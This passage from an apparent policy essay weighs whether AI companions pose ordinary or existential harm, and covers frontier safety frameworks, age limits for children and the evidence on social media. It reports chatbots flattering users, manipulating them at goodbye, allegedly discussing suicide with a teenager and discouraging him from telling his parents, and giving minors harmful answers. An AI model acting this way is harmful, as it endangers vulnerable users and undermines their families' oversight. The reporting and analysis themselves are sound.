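Social media doesn't clearly support the claim of permanence either. It has changed how people argue, find news and spend their evenings, but countries can still regulate it and people can still leave. Leaving a companion may be easier in one respect, because the user doesn't lose contact with anyone else, whereas a teenager who quits the app her classmates use may miss invitations. On the other hand, usually only the user sees a companion's replies, while thousands of people may see a harmful post.

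In *AI companions*, Demanuele and Arai expect companions to repeat the harms of social media "with greater speed, scale, and in far more intimate forms", but they argue that policymakers still have time to act. This is the more urgent form of the ordinary-harm view.

### Trajectory neglect

Li and colleagues published the main reply to the claim that people will notice these harms in October 2026. They call the problem "trajectory neglect", meaning that people underestimate harms that depend on a long history of use when safety work concentrates on vivid catastrophes, single outputs or identifiable incidents. They give three reasons why gradual harms are hard to detect:

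- **Observability.** A reviewer can copy a dangerous answer and inspect it. A user's slow loss of interest in other people's views leaves no comparable record, and each reply along the way may look supportive.
- **Attribution.** A chatbot may add to a user's isolation or be a response to it, the same problem that troubles the loneliness surveys.
- **Measurement.** Researchers have to choose an outcome, a period and a baseline, and an average can hide a group that is doing badly. Searching through many subgroups, however, can produce false alarms.

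Checks on individual messages can miss a harm. Li and colleagues cite a study of social media in which users who got positive feedback for expressing moral outrage became more likely to express it again. A moderator who read each post separately might have found nothing to remove.

Li and colleagues suspect that conversational AI could tighten this feedback loop. A feed mostly chooses among existing posts, but a chatbot can write a new answer to the objection a user has just raised. It can also remember what worked in a conversation about a job and use it in one about a marriage. They present this as a hypothesis about what the design makes possible, and they have not compared the size of the effects. The most direct evidence they cite is a three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in which repeated conversations with a sycophantic AI affected how people sought advice and how satisfied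 they were with their real social contacts. The study was long enough to show that effects can reach beyond a single chat, but too short to show that they last.

The thesis weakens the ordinary-harm argument without refuting it. If harms are hard to see, nobody should count on people correcting them promptly, and a company that tests only single replies can't show that a companion is safe for years of use. But a harm can stay hidden for decades and still be reversible once someone discovers it, as with lead in petrol. Li and colleagues argue only that low visibility is a poor reason to take a harm less seriously. They do not rank accumulative harms above existential threats or assume the two are equally severe.

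Their remedies are also ordinary product safety measures. They want developers to test whole conversation histories, with different memory settings, pauses and changes of topic, and to follow real users over time, because simulated users can't show whether a person has become dependent. They would require much less testing for a tool that does one small task than for a permanent personal adviser. Searching for harmful patterns requires access to very private conversations, so they warn that it must not become an excuse for unlimited surveillance.

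### What would show that the view is wrong

The ordinary-harm view would fail if evidence showed that companions were destroying people's ability or willingness to correct the damage, but a larger number of victims would not refute it.

One sign that companion harms are not ordinary would be harm that persists after use stops. Researchers could ask heavy users to give up their companions for six months and compare them with similar users who carried on. If their friendships and independent judgement recovered, that would support the ordinary-harm view. If they did not, and the result held in many countries and age groups, the damage would be more lasting than the comparison with other habit-forming products suggests.

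Failed attempts at correction would be more worrying. OpenAI restored GPT-4o after protests but retired it six months later. If companies or governments repeatedly tried to withdraw products with well-documented dangers, and attached users defeated them each time, by larger margins and in rival countries, it would be hard to argue that the existing tools were enough.

The most telling evidence would come from a long trial of whether companions change what people want. It could randomly assign people to different chatbots, show everyone the same strong evidence that a product was harming its users or taking decisions out of human hands, and ask whether they would support limits on it. If users of warm, sycophantic companions became steadily less willing to support limits, companions would be weakening the response the ordinary-harm argument relies on. The effect would also have to spread to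 most of the population and last across generations, because a small group of loyal users can be outvoted and children often reject their parents' habits.

Nobody can observe in advance whether a harm will be permanent, so a society that waited for proof might get it only after losing the ability to respond. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls a general version of this problem an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may be ineffective or harmful and acting late may leave society exposed. Society would get some warning while it could still act by tracking trends in how well users recover after quitting, how successful product withdrawals are and how much users support limits.

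## What changes in practice when a risk is called existential

A government that sees AI companions as a consumer hazard will probably leave them to its consumer regulator, wait for evidence of injury and reject rules that cost more than they save. If it sees the same companions as an existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or long-term potential, it can't safely wait for the first case, and almost any cost can look reasonable.

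### Responsibility, evidence and cost

AI companies already have special rules for the dangers they consider most serious. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies to "severe" harm, defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. That is far short of extinction, but the framework shows how a company's decisions change once it puts a danger in a separate category.

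Responsibility for the risk moves to more senior people in the company. At OpenAI, a group of leaders reviews the evidence on each dangerous capability, top management decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. When a product has an ordinary defect, customers, courts and regulators do much of this work after it is on sale.

The burden of proof also shifts to the developer, which has to show that its model is safe enough. A carmaker usually recalls a car after crashes or complaints, whereas OpenAI accepts that it may need safeguards against harms that have never happened. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for regulators, the company adds that it has sometimes treated a model as dangerous because it could not rule the danger out.

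Companies also accept higher costs to reduce an existential risk than most would to make a chatbot slightly less flattering. If a model reaches the framework's "Critical" level, OpenAI promises to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that its model Astra was the first to reach that level, because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected computer systems without step-by-step guidance. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead.

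These rules make sense for a disaster that nobody would survive to learn from. But they also give anyone who wants a product restricted a reason to call it an existential risk. A critic who gets AI companions classified that way no longer has to show that they hurt many people. Regulators therefore need to require as much evidence for the classification as they would normally require for the harm.

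### How a tiny probability can dominate the sum

The effect of calling a risk existential is easy to see in a cost-benefit analysis. All the numbers in this example are invented except the population size.

Suppose that a regulator can afford only one of two measures. Measure A bans certain manipulative designs and prevents 2,000 serious injuries a year for ten years. Measure B is a research programme that lowers the chance of human extinction over the same ten years by one in a million. If ten serious injuries count as much as one death, the two measures are worth

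$$A = \frac{2{,}000 \times 10}{10} = 2{,}000 \text{ deaths}, \qquad B = 8 \text{ billion} \times \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} = 8{,}000 \text{ deaths}.$$

Measure B wins by four to one, although it will almost certainly make no difference to whether humanity survives.

The gap becomes enormous if the regulator counts people who haven't been born. In his 2013 paper, Bostrom estimated that the Earth could support at least $10^{16}$ future lives, assuming a population of one billion for a billion years. By that estimate, measure B is worth ten billion lives. Even if measure A prevented two million injuries a year instead of 2,000, the figure for measure B would be 5,000 times as large.

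The result depends on the figure of one in a million, which nobody can measure. A regulator can count injuries before and after a ban, but can't measure extinction risk this way because humanity can go extinct only once. Even if researchers could run a trial on copies of Earth, and the risk of extinction were 1% without the programme, the trial would need about 155 billion Earths in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the reduction.

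Experts cannot reliably tell whether a measure lowers a risk by one in a million or one in a hundred million. At the lower figure, measure B saves only 80 of the people now alive on average, and measure A saves 25 times as many. Measure B could also backfire, for example by helping someone build a more dangerous system. If it had a 60% chance of lowering the risk by one in a million and a 40% chance of raising it by as much, it would prevent an average of 1,600 deaths, which is still fewer than measure A.

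Someone who favours measure B can reply that ignoring an unmeasurable probability treats it as zero, which is also a guess and probably a worse one. Governments prepare for nuclear war without knowing how often such wars occur. This reply is good when the mechanism is well understood, as it is with nuclear weapons, but weaker for companions, because the evidence does not extend to the steps that would make a loss of human influence permanent.

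If huge stakes could make up for any amount of doubt, people could win every argument by naming larger stakes. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed mugger persuades Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising an astronomical reward. A regulator can guard against it by asking for a causal chain and a range of probabilities, then checking whether the decision stays the same across that range. In the example, the decision changes, so the calculation can't settle it.

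### Where company and EU rules put manipulation and dependence

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, included persuasion among the dangers it tracked. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, quotes its highest threshold, which was roughly a model that could get almost anyone to act against their own interests. Version 2, dated 15 April 2025, dropped the category. OpenAI now tracks a capability only if it creates a risk that meets five criteria:

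1. There is a plausible causal pathway to severe harm.
2. Tests can measure the capability.
3. The harm would be severe by the framework's definition.
4. The harm is new, in that nobody could have caused it in the same way, or on the same scale, with the tools of 2021.
5. The harm is immediate, or nobody has a feasible way to remedy it.

OpenAI says that persuasion does not fit these criteria, without specifying which ones it fails, and that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. The fifth criterion is the hardest for companions to meet. Emotional dependence develops slowly and people can often do something about it, so it does not meet the criterion even if it eventually harms a great many people. Gradual disempowerment could meet it, because the danger is that people lose every means of putting things right, but that loss may be impossible to demonstrate until it has happened.

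Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe, quoted by Fortune (2025), saw the change as a possible move towards treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. Mowshowitz agrees that society has to respond to persuasive AI but thinks OpenAI should still track it. His objection is strongest for a model far more persuasive than any companion studied so far, one that could persuade almost anyone of almost anything, because it could also persuade people not to respond.

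Constantin reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, this time because Astra could carry out cyberattacks. Two weeks later, OpenAI was still using the framework to classify Astra.

Regulation has meanwhile brought manipulation back as a recognised risk. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. To meet the code and a Californian law, OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026. It lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI.

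The new category, manipulation, is much less developed than the other three. OpenAI has set out tiers of increasing danger for those three but not for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and prefers monitoring after release to testing beforehand. Its definition focuses on election interference and other coordinated campaigns. The severe harms it covers include more than 50 deaths from a single incident, so separate deaths over several years would not meet that threshold, however many there were. A companion that gradually replaces a man's friends does not obviously fit the definition or the severe harms it covers.

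Google comes closer to describing such a companion. The latest version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* that Google DeepMind lists, version 3.1 (17 April 2026), has an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches this threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations over the course of its interactions, and if severe harm could reasonably follow. To study this, Google DeepMind (2026) measures participants' attitudes, then randomly assigns them to a model told to steer them, a model without that explicit instruction, or material that involves no AI. Afterwards, it measures their attitudes and behaviour.

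Google treats manipulation as a form of misuse, in which someone deliberately turns a model on other people, so a company that accidentally made its companion too likeable would not be misusing it. Google also recommends relatively modest security for manipulative models, partly because the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself. For a model that could fully automate its own AI research, it recommends exceptional security, even if this substantially hinders innovation. Google acknowledges that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

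OpenAI tests for emotional dependence separately, as part of routine product safety. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published six months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, added emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for future models. OpenAI looks for signs that someone is attached to the chatbot at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations, an updated GPT-5 followed OpenAI's guidelines 97% of the time, as scored by an automated grader, up from 50% for the previous version. Clinicians who compared the updated model with GPT-4o found 42% fewer undesirable answers.

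These are large improvements, and OpenAI made them without calling dependence a catastrophic risk. But they show that the chatbot gives answers OpenAI prefers, not that fewer users became dependent. Clinicians also disagreed fairly often about what a good answer was, with agreement of 71% to 77% across the mental health topics.

OpenAI has also changed the Model Spec, its rules for model behaviour. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the version of 29 October 2026 is built around five values, including human agency. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and against one that privately decides what a person really wants. The model should instead help users think about what they might later regret, and leave the decision to them. This is sensible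 advice for a chatbot whose user wants to cancel dinner with friends to keep talking, but a written rule does not show how the model will behave.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics of existential-risk talk often say that it draws attention away from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits, and then said how worried they were about different risks. They report that the catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present problems such as bias and misinformation. Throughout, participants were much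 more concerned about the present problems than about catastrophe.

The study is large enough to be good evidence against the simplest form of the distraction argument, which assumes that readers have a fixed amount of worry to divide. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* uses the result to support the broader claim that someone who starts to worry about one danger from AI tends to worry more about the others too.

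But money, staff and parliamentary time are more limited than worry. A minister who cares equally about companions and engineered pandemics may have only one bill to put forward this year, and an experiment with headlines can't show which risk she would choose to address. Inside companies, as Li and colleagues point out, a failure with a clear record is easier to assign to a team than a harm that requires long observation. This could lead to the trajectory neglect they describe even if every employee worries about slow harms.

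Two former Anthropic safety researchers made the opposite complaint in September 2026, saying publicly that existential threats were getting too little attention, according to ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). Both complaints could be correct, since governments may be doing too little about both kinds of danger.

### Does a broader use of the word weaken it?

Some people fear that "existential" will lose its force if applied to AI companions, job losses and bad school essays. Officials who hear the word too often may stop listening. OpenAI gives a similar reason for its high bar for severe harm, which is meant to give the worst risks attention in proportion to their size. A promise to halt development would also be hard to keep if dozens of ordinary product faults could trigger it.

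A narrow definition of existential risk can exclude a catastrophe simply because it is slow. Calling AI companions a possible "existential risk factor", Ord's term, leaves the question open without treating every unhappy user as evidence of an existential threat. It may also help that the term is too awkward for headlines.

Disagreement over the word "existential" can also divide people who want the same rules. A parent whose son is addicted to an AI companion and a researcher who fears humanity's gradual disempowerment could both support banning companions from manipulating users who try to say goodbye. But if the researcher insists that the son's case matters mainly for what it could mean for humanity, the parent has good reason to stop working with the researcher.

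Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public pressure. They tested messages on 1,063 people and conclude that concern about AI rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. This suggests that people who worry about extinction could win allies by talking about companions as an ordinary harm. But people who respond well to a message may not join a campaign, and those who join to protect teenagers might not stay to argue about superintelligence.

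### Which measures need the label

Several measures make sense whichever view is right, while others depend on one of them.

| Measure | If the harms are ordinary | If companions add to existential risk |
|---|---|---|
| Testing for sycophancy and dependence, including over months of use | Justified: protects users' judgement and relationships | Justified: helps people stay able to notice and resist a loss of control |
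| Ban on manipulative replies to a goodbye | Justified: lets people stop when they want to | Justified: weakens one source of attachment |
| Plans for withdrawing a model quickly, with support for its users | Justified: works like a product recall | Justified: makes it easier to remove an unsafe model |
| Treatment for addiction and compensation for victims | Justified: helps the people who were hurt | Little bearing on whether humanity could recover |
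| Refusing to release the weights of a companion model because users might resist its withdrawal | Hard to justify on this ground alone | Justified if attachment would keep a dangerous model running |
| Halting development of more capable models until safeguards exist | Out of proportion to the harm | Justified if the models themselves threaten human control |
| Ban on companions for all adults | Hard to justify while average effects look small | Justified only with much better evidence of permanent damage |

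Even people who support the same measure may disagree about how long to keep it. If a large trial found that a ban on manipulative goodbyes did not improve users' well-being, someone who holds the ordinary-harm view should be willing to repeal it. Someone worried about gradual disempowerment might want to keep it, because a trial of a year or two can't rule out cultural change over several decades. A law could require a review after a fixed period and state in advance which results would count for or against renewal, so that the two sides have to settle those criteria before they vote.

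The measures that only the existential view supports mostly concern powerful AI in general. Halting the development of a model like Astra might be wise because it can break into computer systems, but banning companions would not reduce that risk.

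## Why children might need different rules

As long as the average effects of AI companions on adults look small, governments have little reason to ban them for everyone. Rules for children need a separate argument, because the usual objection to protecting people from their own choices is weaker for a twelve-year-old. John Stuart Mill made the classic case for that objection in *On Liberty* (1859), but he applied it only to people "in the maturity of their faculties".

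The argument for age-based rules has four premises:

1. Companions can harm children more easily than adults.
2. Children are worse at judging what a companion is doing and at stopping.
3. Children are still learning to manage relationships, so a poor substitute could cost them skills that most adults already have.
4. Adults may take such risks for themselves, whereas children can't yet give the kind of consent that would make the risk their own business.

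If all four hold, a government may restrict for children what it should allow for adults. The restrictions could range from removing sexual role-play to barring children from the product entirely.

### Testing the premises

It is plausible that AI companions harm children more easily than adults, but there is little direct evidence for this. DSIT's *Understanding the impact of smartphones and social media on children and young* (2026), a review for the UK's technology ministry, reports that a panel of 14 British scholars looked for systematic reviews of how time spent on AI chat apps affects adolescents' mental health and found none. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* cites a study in which the share of adolescents showing signs of relying on AI companions rose from 17% to 24% between two surveys. The rise was steeper among more vulnerable adolescents,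 so their troubles may have come before the reliance, and the figures include no adults for comparison.

The evidence on judgement and self-control is better. Icenogle, Steinberg and colleagues (2019) tested more than 5,000 people aged 10 to 30 in 11 countries. Reasoning and memory reached adult levels at about 16, but self-restraint and related traits went on maturing past 18. A sixteen-year-old may therefore understand that a companion is software and still be unable to close it at one in the morning. Adults also struggle with this, as the experiments on manipulative replies to goodbyes showed, so the difference is one of degree. Because adults struggle too, there is a reason to forbid such replies to users of any age.

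In the same American Academy of Arts and Sciences publication, the psychologist Sherry Turkle argues that "children should not be the consumers of relational AI". When a chatbot promises to be on someone's side for ever, an adult can compare it with the friend who stocked the fridge after a funeral. Children have had fewer such friends, and Turkle fears that they will learn what friendship is from a machine that can't show them how love, envy and generosity mix. Her argument rests on how children develop, and no study has yet tested it over a childhood. Children also talk to dolls and imaginary friends without coming to expect the same of their classmates, though a doll, unlike a chatbot, doesn't reply. A shy teenager might use a chatbot to rehearse a difficult conversation, but nobody has shown that such practice carries over to conversations with people.

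The last premise requires only that adults have a stronger claim than children to decide for themselves, so it can hold even if an emotionally dependent adult isn't choosing freely. It leaves open who should decide for a child. Many people would say the parents, but parents often don't know whether or how their children use AI. In Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI*, 64% of American teenagers said they used chatbots, while only about half of parents thought their teenager did. Public Citizen, an advocacy group that wants companions kept away from minors, reports in *Counterfeit Companionship* that two-thirds of parents in another survey had "no idea" how their children were interacting with AI.

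### Mature fourteen-year-olds and children's rights

Any age limit will misclassify some people. Suppose, for illustration, that people become ready for an AI companion at 16 on average, with a standard deviation of two years. A limit of 16 would keep out the 16% of fourteen-year-olds who are already ready and let in the half of sixteen-year-olds who are not ready.

Testing each child's maturity would in principle be more accurate than setting an age limit, but someone would have to design the test, give it to millions of children and hear their appeals, and the results would probably favour children whose parents could coach them. Age limits are crude but apply to everyone equally, which is why countries use them for driving and voting. The harm from misjudging a child's maturity also depends on what the rule restricts. A mature fourteen-year-old who is barred only from romantic role-play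 loses much less than one who can't use a chatbot for chemistry homework.

Children also have rights of their own. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which nearly every country has ratified but the United States has not, protects their privacy and access to information, and requires governments to give weight to their views. It also requires governments to protect children from harm, so it doesn't rule out age limits, but a government should be able to explain why a milder rule wouldn't be enough. A rule that depends on parental consent, for example, could expose a teenager to their parents if they want to ask about being gay or about violence at home.

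Taking children's views seriously would mean asking the children a rule would affect. Supporters of limits often cite a British survey in which 55% of people aged 16 to 24 said life would be better if under-16s were banned from social media. Those respondents had the benefit of hindsight, but none of them would have lost access under the ban.

### How many teenagers use companions

The best-known figure, from Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025), is that 72% of American teenagers have used an AI companion. The organisation, which campaigns for children's safety in media, surveyed 1,060 people aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2025. Over half used companions at least a few times a month, and about one in three found the conversations at least as satisfying as those with real friends.

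The survey's broad definition covered "digital friends or characters" that a person can talk to at any time, and included tools such as ChatGPT and Claude, according to Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025). Only a little over one in ten of the users had sought emotional support or mental health advice (Education Week, 2025). That would be fewer than a tenth of all teenagers. Pew Research Center got a similar result that autumn when it asked 1,458 teenagers about specific uses, with 12% reporting emotional support or advice and 16% casual conversation.

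Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a March 2026 survey of 1,204 children aged 9 to 17, found more emotional use than Pew's survey did. Of the children who used AI, 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it. A quarter of that group, or about 9% of young AI users, sometimes felt AI understood them better than most people do. Use may have grown in the six months between the surveys, but Common Sense Media's question was also broader, because "personal problems" covers more than emotional support.

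The 2026 survey gives some support to the premise about judgement. Only 35% of the children knew that AI can't tell true statements from false ones, although many adults might not know this either. One in five young users said it would be hard to go without AI for a month, but only 4% said it would be very hard. Loneliness was more common among daily users (54%) than among children who used AI less than once a month or never (33%). Common Sense Media acknowledges that lonely children may be turning to AI for support. The surveys of adults have the same problem of reverse causation.

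The effect on a vulnerable minority may again matter more than the average effect. Public Citizen describes a survey of 1,000 British children by the non-profit Internet Matters, in which 12% of those who used companions said they had nobody else to talk to. Among users with disabilities, special educational needs or similar difficulties, 23% said so. An age limit would take the companion away from these children without giving them anyone else to talk to.

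### Tests by researchers posing as minors

Several campaign groups have tested what chatbots tell children by pretending to be children. In August 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate reported that its researchers had posed as 13-year-olds and asked ChatGPT about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. They then sent the model the same 60 requests repeatedly and judged 53% of the 1,200 answers harmful. A month later, ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative reported that adults using children's accounts had spent 50 hours talking to chatbots on Character.AI. They counted 669 harmful exchanges, about one every four and a half minutes, and many were sexual.

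The testers were looking for failures, and organisations that favour restrictions scored the results, so these rates don't measure what an ordinary teenager encounters. But the safeguards often failed when someone claiming to be a child asked for something dangerous, and troubled children are the most likely to ask. In the 2026 survey by Common Sense Media, 17% of young chatbot users said a chatbot had shown or told them something unsuitable for their age. Only a third of them had told a trusted adult, so parents and teachers would not hear about most such incidents.

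### The Garcia and Raine cases

Two lawsuits over the deaths of teenagers have shaped much of the debate. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google in a federal court in Florida. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February, aged 14, after using the app for about ten months. At the time, Apple's App Store rated the app for ages 12 and up, according to Public Citizen. Garcia alleged that the product was defective, that one of its characters had drawn her son into an emotional and sexual relationship, and that the company had failed to protect him when he spoke of suicide.

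The companies asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the US Constitution protects a chatbot's output as speech. In May 2025 the judge declined to accept this argument at that early stage and allowed most of the claims to go ahead, including product liability claims about the app's design. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026 on undisclosed terms, so no court decided whether Character.AI caused the death. But other families could see from the ruling that such a claim could survive a motion to dismiss.

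Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot. Their son Adam had died by suicide that April, aged 16. The family alleges that he first used ChatGPT mainly for schoolwork, that it became his confidant, and that over several months it discussed suicide with him and discouraged him from telling his parents. OpenAI denied responsibility in its reply to the court, arguing that Adam had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

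In a passage that Public Citizen quotes, OpenAI had already conceded in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, as "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". A chatbot that responds well to a first mention of suicide may respond badly weeks later, when a child has come to rely on it. Still, a complaint presents one side, and suicide seldom has a single cause, so the cases are much better evidence of what a chatbot can say to a child in crisis than of how many deaths chatbots cause.

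State attorneys general joined the litigation in 2026. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January, accusing it of exposing children to sexual content and encouragement to self-harm. Florida sued OpenAI in June, and eight more states followed on 14 October. Tech Policy Press reported that they accuse OpenAI of presenting ChatGPT as safe, particularly for children, when it was not. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for younger users and wants to work with the states. A state that sues over misleading safety claims may not have to prove that a chatbot caused a particular death, which was the hardest part of the families' cases.

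### Advice from health bodies

Common Sense Media recommends that nobody under 18 use AI companions. According to Public Citizen, the American Psychological Association (APA) and the Jed Foundation, a suicide prevention charity, also advise against companions for teenagers. The APA was less categorical in its own health advisory of June 2025. It asked developers to build different products for adolescents and adults, set boundaries on simulated relationships and steer young users towards real ones.

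Because there is so little research on minors, such advice rests largely on general knowledge of child development, tests like those above and experience with social media. People who want early limits on companions often say that governments waited too long with social media. Whether they are right depends on a dispute that researchers have not settled.

### Haidt's case against social media

The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media had greatly damaged teenagers' mental health. Haidt and Rausch (2026) set out the evidence again in *Social media is harming adolescents at a scale large enough to cause*, including surveys of young people and internal company documents. They distinguish direct harms, such as sexual extortion and bullying, from a gradual increase in depression and anxiety. Researchers mostly agree about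 the direct harms. In Instagram's own survey, 13% of users aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances in the previous week.

The argument about depression is based on several kinds of study. In a British cohort of 10,904 fourteen-year-olds, those who spent at least five hours a day on social media were about twice as likely to be depressed as those who spent under an hour. A combined analysis of 32 experiments with 5,544 people found that cutting down on social media reduced depression by 0.19 standard deviations and anxiety by 0.28. Haidt and Rausch also cite studies in four countries in which mental health worsened as fast internet arrived, especially among young women and girls.

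Haidt and Rausch argue that such effects are large for a whole population. On a common well-being scale, about 7.7% of people score below a cut-off that suggests depression. If everyone's score rose by 0.22 standard deviations, about 5% would score below it, roughly a third fewer. The arithmetic is correct, but the estimate depends on a result from short experiments applying equally to everyone.

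### Replies from Odgers, Orben and Przybylski

The psychologist Candice Odgers reviewed Haidt's book for *Nature*. In *The great rewiring* (Odgers, 2024), she writes that hundreds of researchers have looked for large effects and found "a mix of no, small and mixed associations". She argues that studies that follow people over time suggest that teenagers who already have mental health problems use social media more or differently. She supports reforms to the platforms but expects age limits to fail or backfire, and fears that blaming social media distracts from the real causes of distress. In a later talk, described in Platformer's *Why social media bans are gaining steam*, she named the growing number of bans as what people are getting wrong about teenagers and technology.

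The two sides partly describe the same numbers differently. Suppose that a quarter of girls are heavy users, and that 20% of them are depressed compared with 10% of the others. Heavy users then have twice the risk of depression. That sounds alarming, but the correlation is only 0.13, and heavy use accounts for less than 2% of the variation in depression, which sounds trivial. Haidt and Rausch point out that one large review, often cited as showing no effect, also found a correlation of 0.13 for depression taken separately.

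Researchers disagree about whether social media harms adolescents' mental health. Amy Orben, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, directed the British government's review of the evidence. The panel found a small but consistent correlation, and some evidence that heavier use comes before a decline in mental health. But only one of the seven reviews it examined was high-quality, and it found no experiments that reduced social media use among healthy adolescents, according to DSIT. This is a serious gap in Haidt's case, because the experiments he relies on mostly involved adults. The participants also knew they were cutting down, so some may have felt better because they expected to.

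Andrew Przybylski of Oxford focuses on how scientific bodies turn this evidence into advice. He and Lloyd-Hurwitz compared reports by the APA, the US National Academies and the US Surgeon General in *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care* (2026). Fewer than 1% of the reports' sources overlapped, and their conclusions differed. The APA concluded that social media is neither inherently good nor bad for young people, the National Academies cautioned against population-wide measures, and the Surgeon General called for stricter limits on access.

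They also disagreed about who should have to prove what. The Surgeon General saw too little evidence that social media is safe, while the National Academies saw too little that it causes harm at the level of the population. Both can be true. Haidt and Rausch ask readers to decide on the balance of probabilities, and argue that making children wait until 16 costs little. If $p$ is the probability that a product is harmful, $H$ the harm a limit would prevent in that case and $C$ the cost of the limit, the limit is worthwhile when

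$$pH > C, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{C}{H}.$$

If the burden of a restriction, $C$, is a tenth of the harm it would prevent, a probability of harm just above 10% is enough to justify it. Agreeing on $C$ is the hard part, because it is small for a girl with many friends nearby and may be large for an isolated boy whose only friends are online.

### Differences between teenagers

*The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health* (Vijayakumar, Dashti and colleagues, June 2026) weakens Odgers's claim about which comes first. The researchers surveyed 1,195 children in Melbourne every year and accounted for their earlier symptoms, sleep, bullying and support from parents. Using social media for more than two hours a day, rather than less than one, was associated with about six more cases of severe depressive symptoms per 100 adolescents a year later. Among girls aged 12 and 13, the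 difference was about 11 per 100, with a plausible range of 3 to 19. The overall results for anxiety and self-harm were inconclusive. Unmeasured factors could still explain part of the pattern, and the researchers had to estimate missing answers for most participants.

Other studies also found differences by age and sex. Orben, Przybylski and colleagues (2022) found that heavier use predicted lower life satisfaction a year later in girls aged 11 to 13 and boys aged 14 to 15. Haidt and Rausch cite these ages to support an age limit of 16. But Orben and colleagues also found a sensitive period at 19, which no proposed limit would cover. Children and Screens' *Social Media and Youth Mental Health* (2026) reports stronger links with depression between the ages of 11 and 15, and stronger links in girls than in boys.

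Teenagers of the same age and sex also react differently to social media. Beyens and colleagues (2020) questioned 63 Dutch teenagers several times a day for a week. After passively scrolling, 46% tended to feel better, 10% tended to feel worse and the rest felt no different. Momentary feelings are a poor guide to depression, but the result shows that an average effect near zero can hide a group that feels worse.

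In *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents*, Bilston, Brown and colleagues (2026) at the University of New South Wales surveyed 365 Australians aged 10 to 15 shortly before the country's social media age limit took effect. Children who had started using social media younger had more symptoms of anxiety and depression, but age of first use accounted for only about 5% of the variation in anxiety and 3% in depression. The analysis appears to include about 100 children who had never used social media, which would make it partly a comparison of users with non-users.

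Susanne Schweizer, one of the researchers, said that starting age seemed to matter more than having an account, according to The Educator's *Earlier social media use linked to poorer teen mental health*. The estimates are too imprecise to establish that difference. A single survey also can't show whether early use made children anxious, or whether anxious children, or those with less supervision, started earlier. The team plans to follow the participants for a year. In a companion study, socially sensitive young people found online contact easier than meeting in person, so they may lose more than others if they have to start later.

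### How far the comparison with social media extends to companions

AI companions resemble social media in several ways that matter for children. Companies may profit from both by holding children's attention, often late at night when they would otherwise be asleep. If early adolescence is a sensitive period for social media use, it may well be one for companion use too. Both are also hard to study because children report their own use inaccurately and unhappy children may use both more.

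Companion apps and social media differ in many of their direct harms. The typical dangers of a companion app are sycophancy, dependence, sexual role-play and bad advice in a crisis. It doesn't normally introduce a child to predatory strangers or classmates who bully, and it doesn't show photographs of prettier girls. Studies of Instagram provide very little evidence about the dangers of companion apps, so the effect sizes from social media can't simply be applied to them.

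One of Haidt's best arguments for a rule that covers everyone is also weaker for AI companions. In a study by Bursztyn and colleagues (2023), American students wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok for a month and $47 to give up Instagram, but they would pay to give up the apps if most others on campus did too. Students stayed partly because the others did, so only a common rule could get them all to leave. A teenager who gives up a companion doesn't lose contact with classmates, so a family can act alone.

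A ban on general-purpose chatbots would also deprive teenagers of more than a ban on Instagram would, because 54% of American teenagers in a Pew Research Center survey had used chatbots for schoolwork. This favours restricting companion features over banning children from the whole product. Researchers would need experiments on adolescents themselves to find out whether such restrictions help. Orben's declaration of interests at the Science Media Centre lists a trial in Bradford that reduces social media use. A similar trial could randomly give some teenagers a chatbot without companion features and compare their friendships and mental health with those of teenagers who kept the ordinary version.

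## Laws that set ages for companions, chatbots and social media

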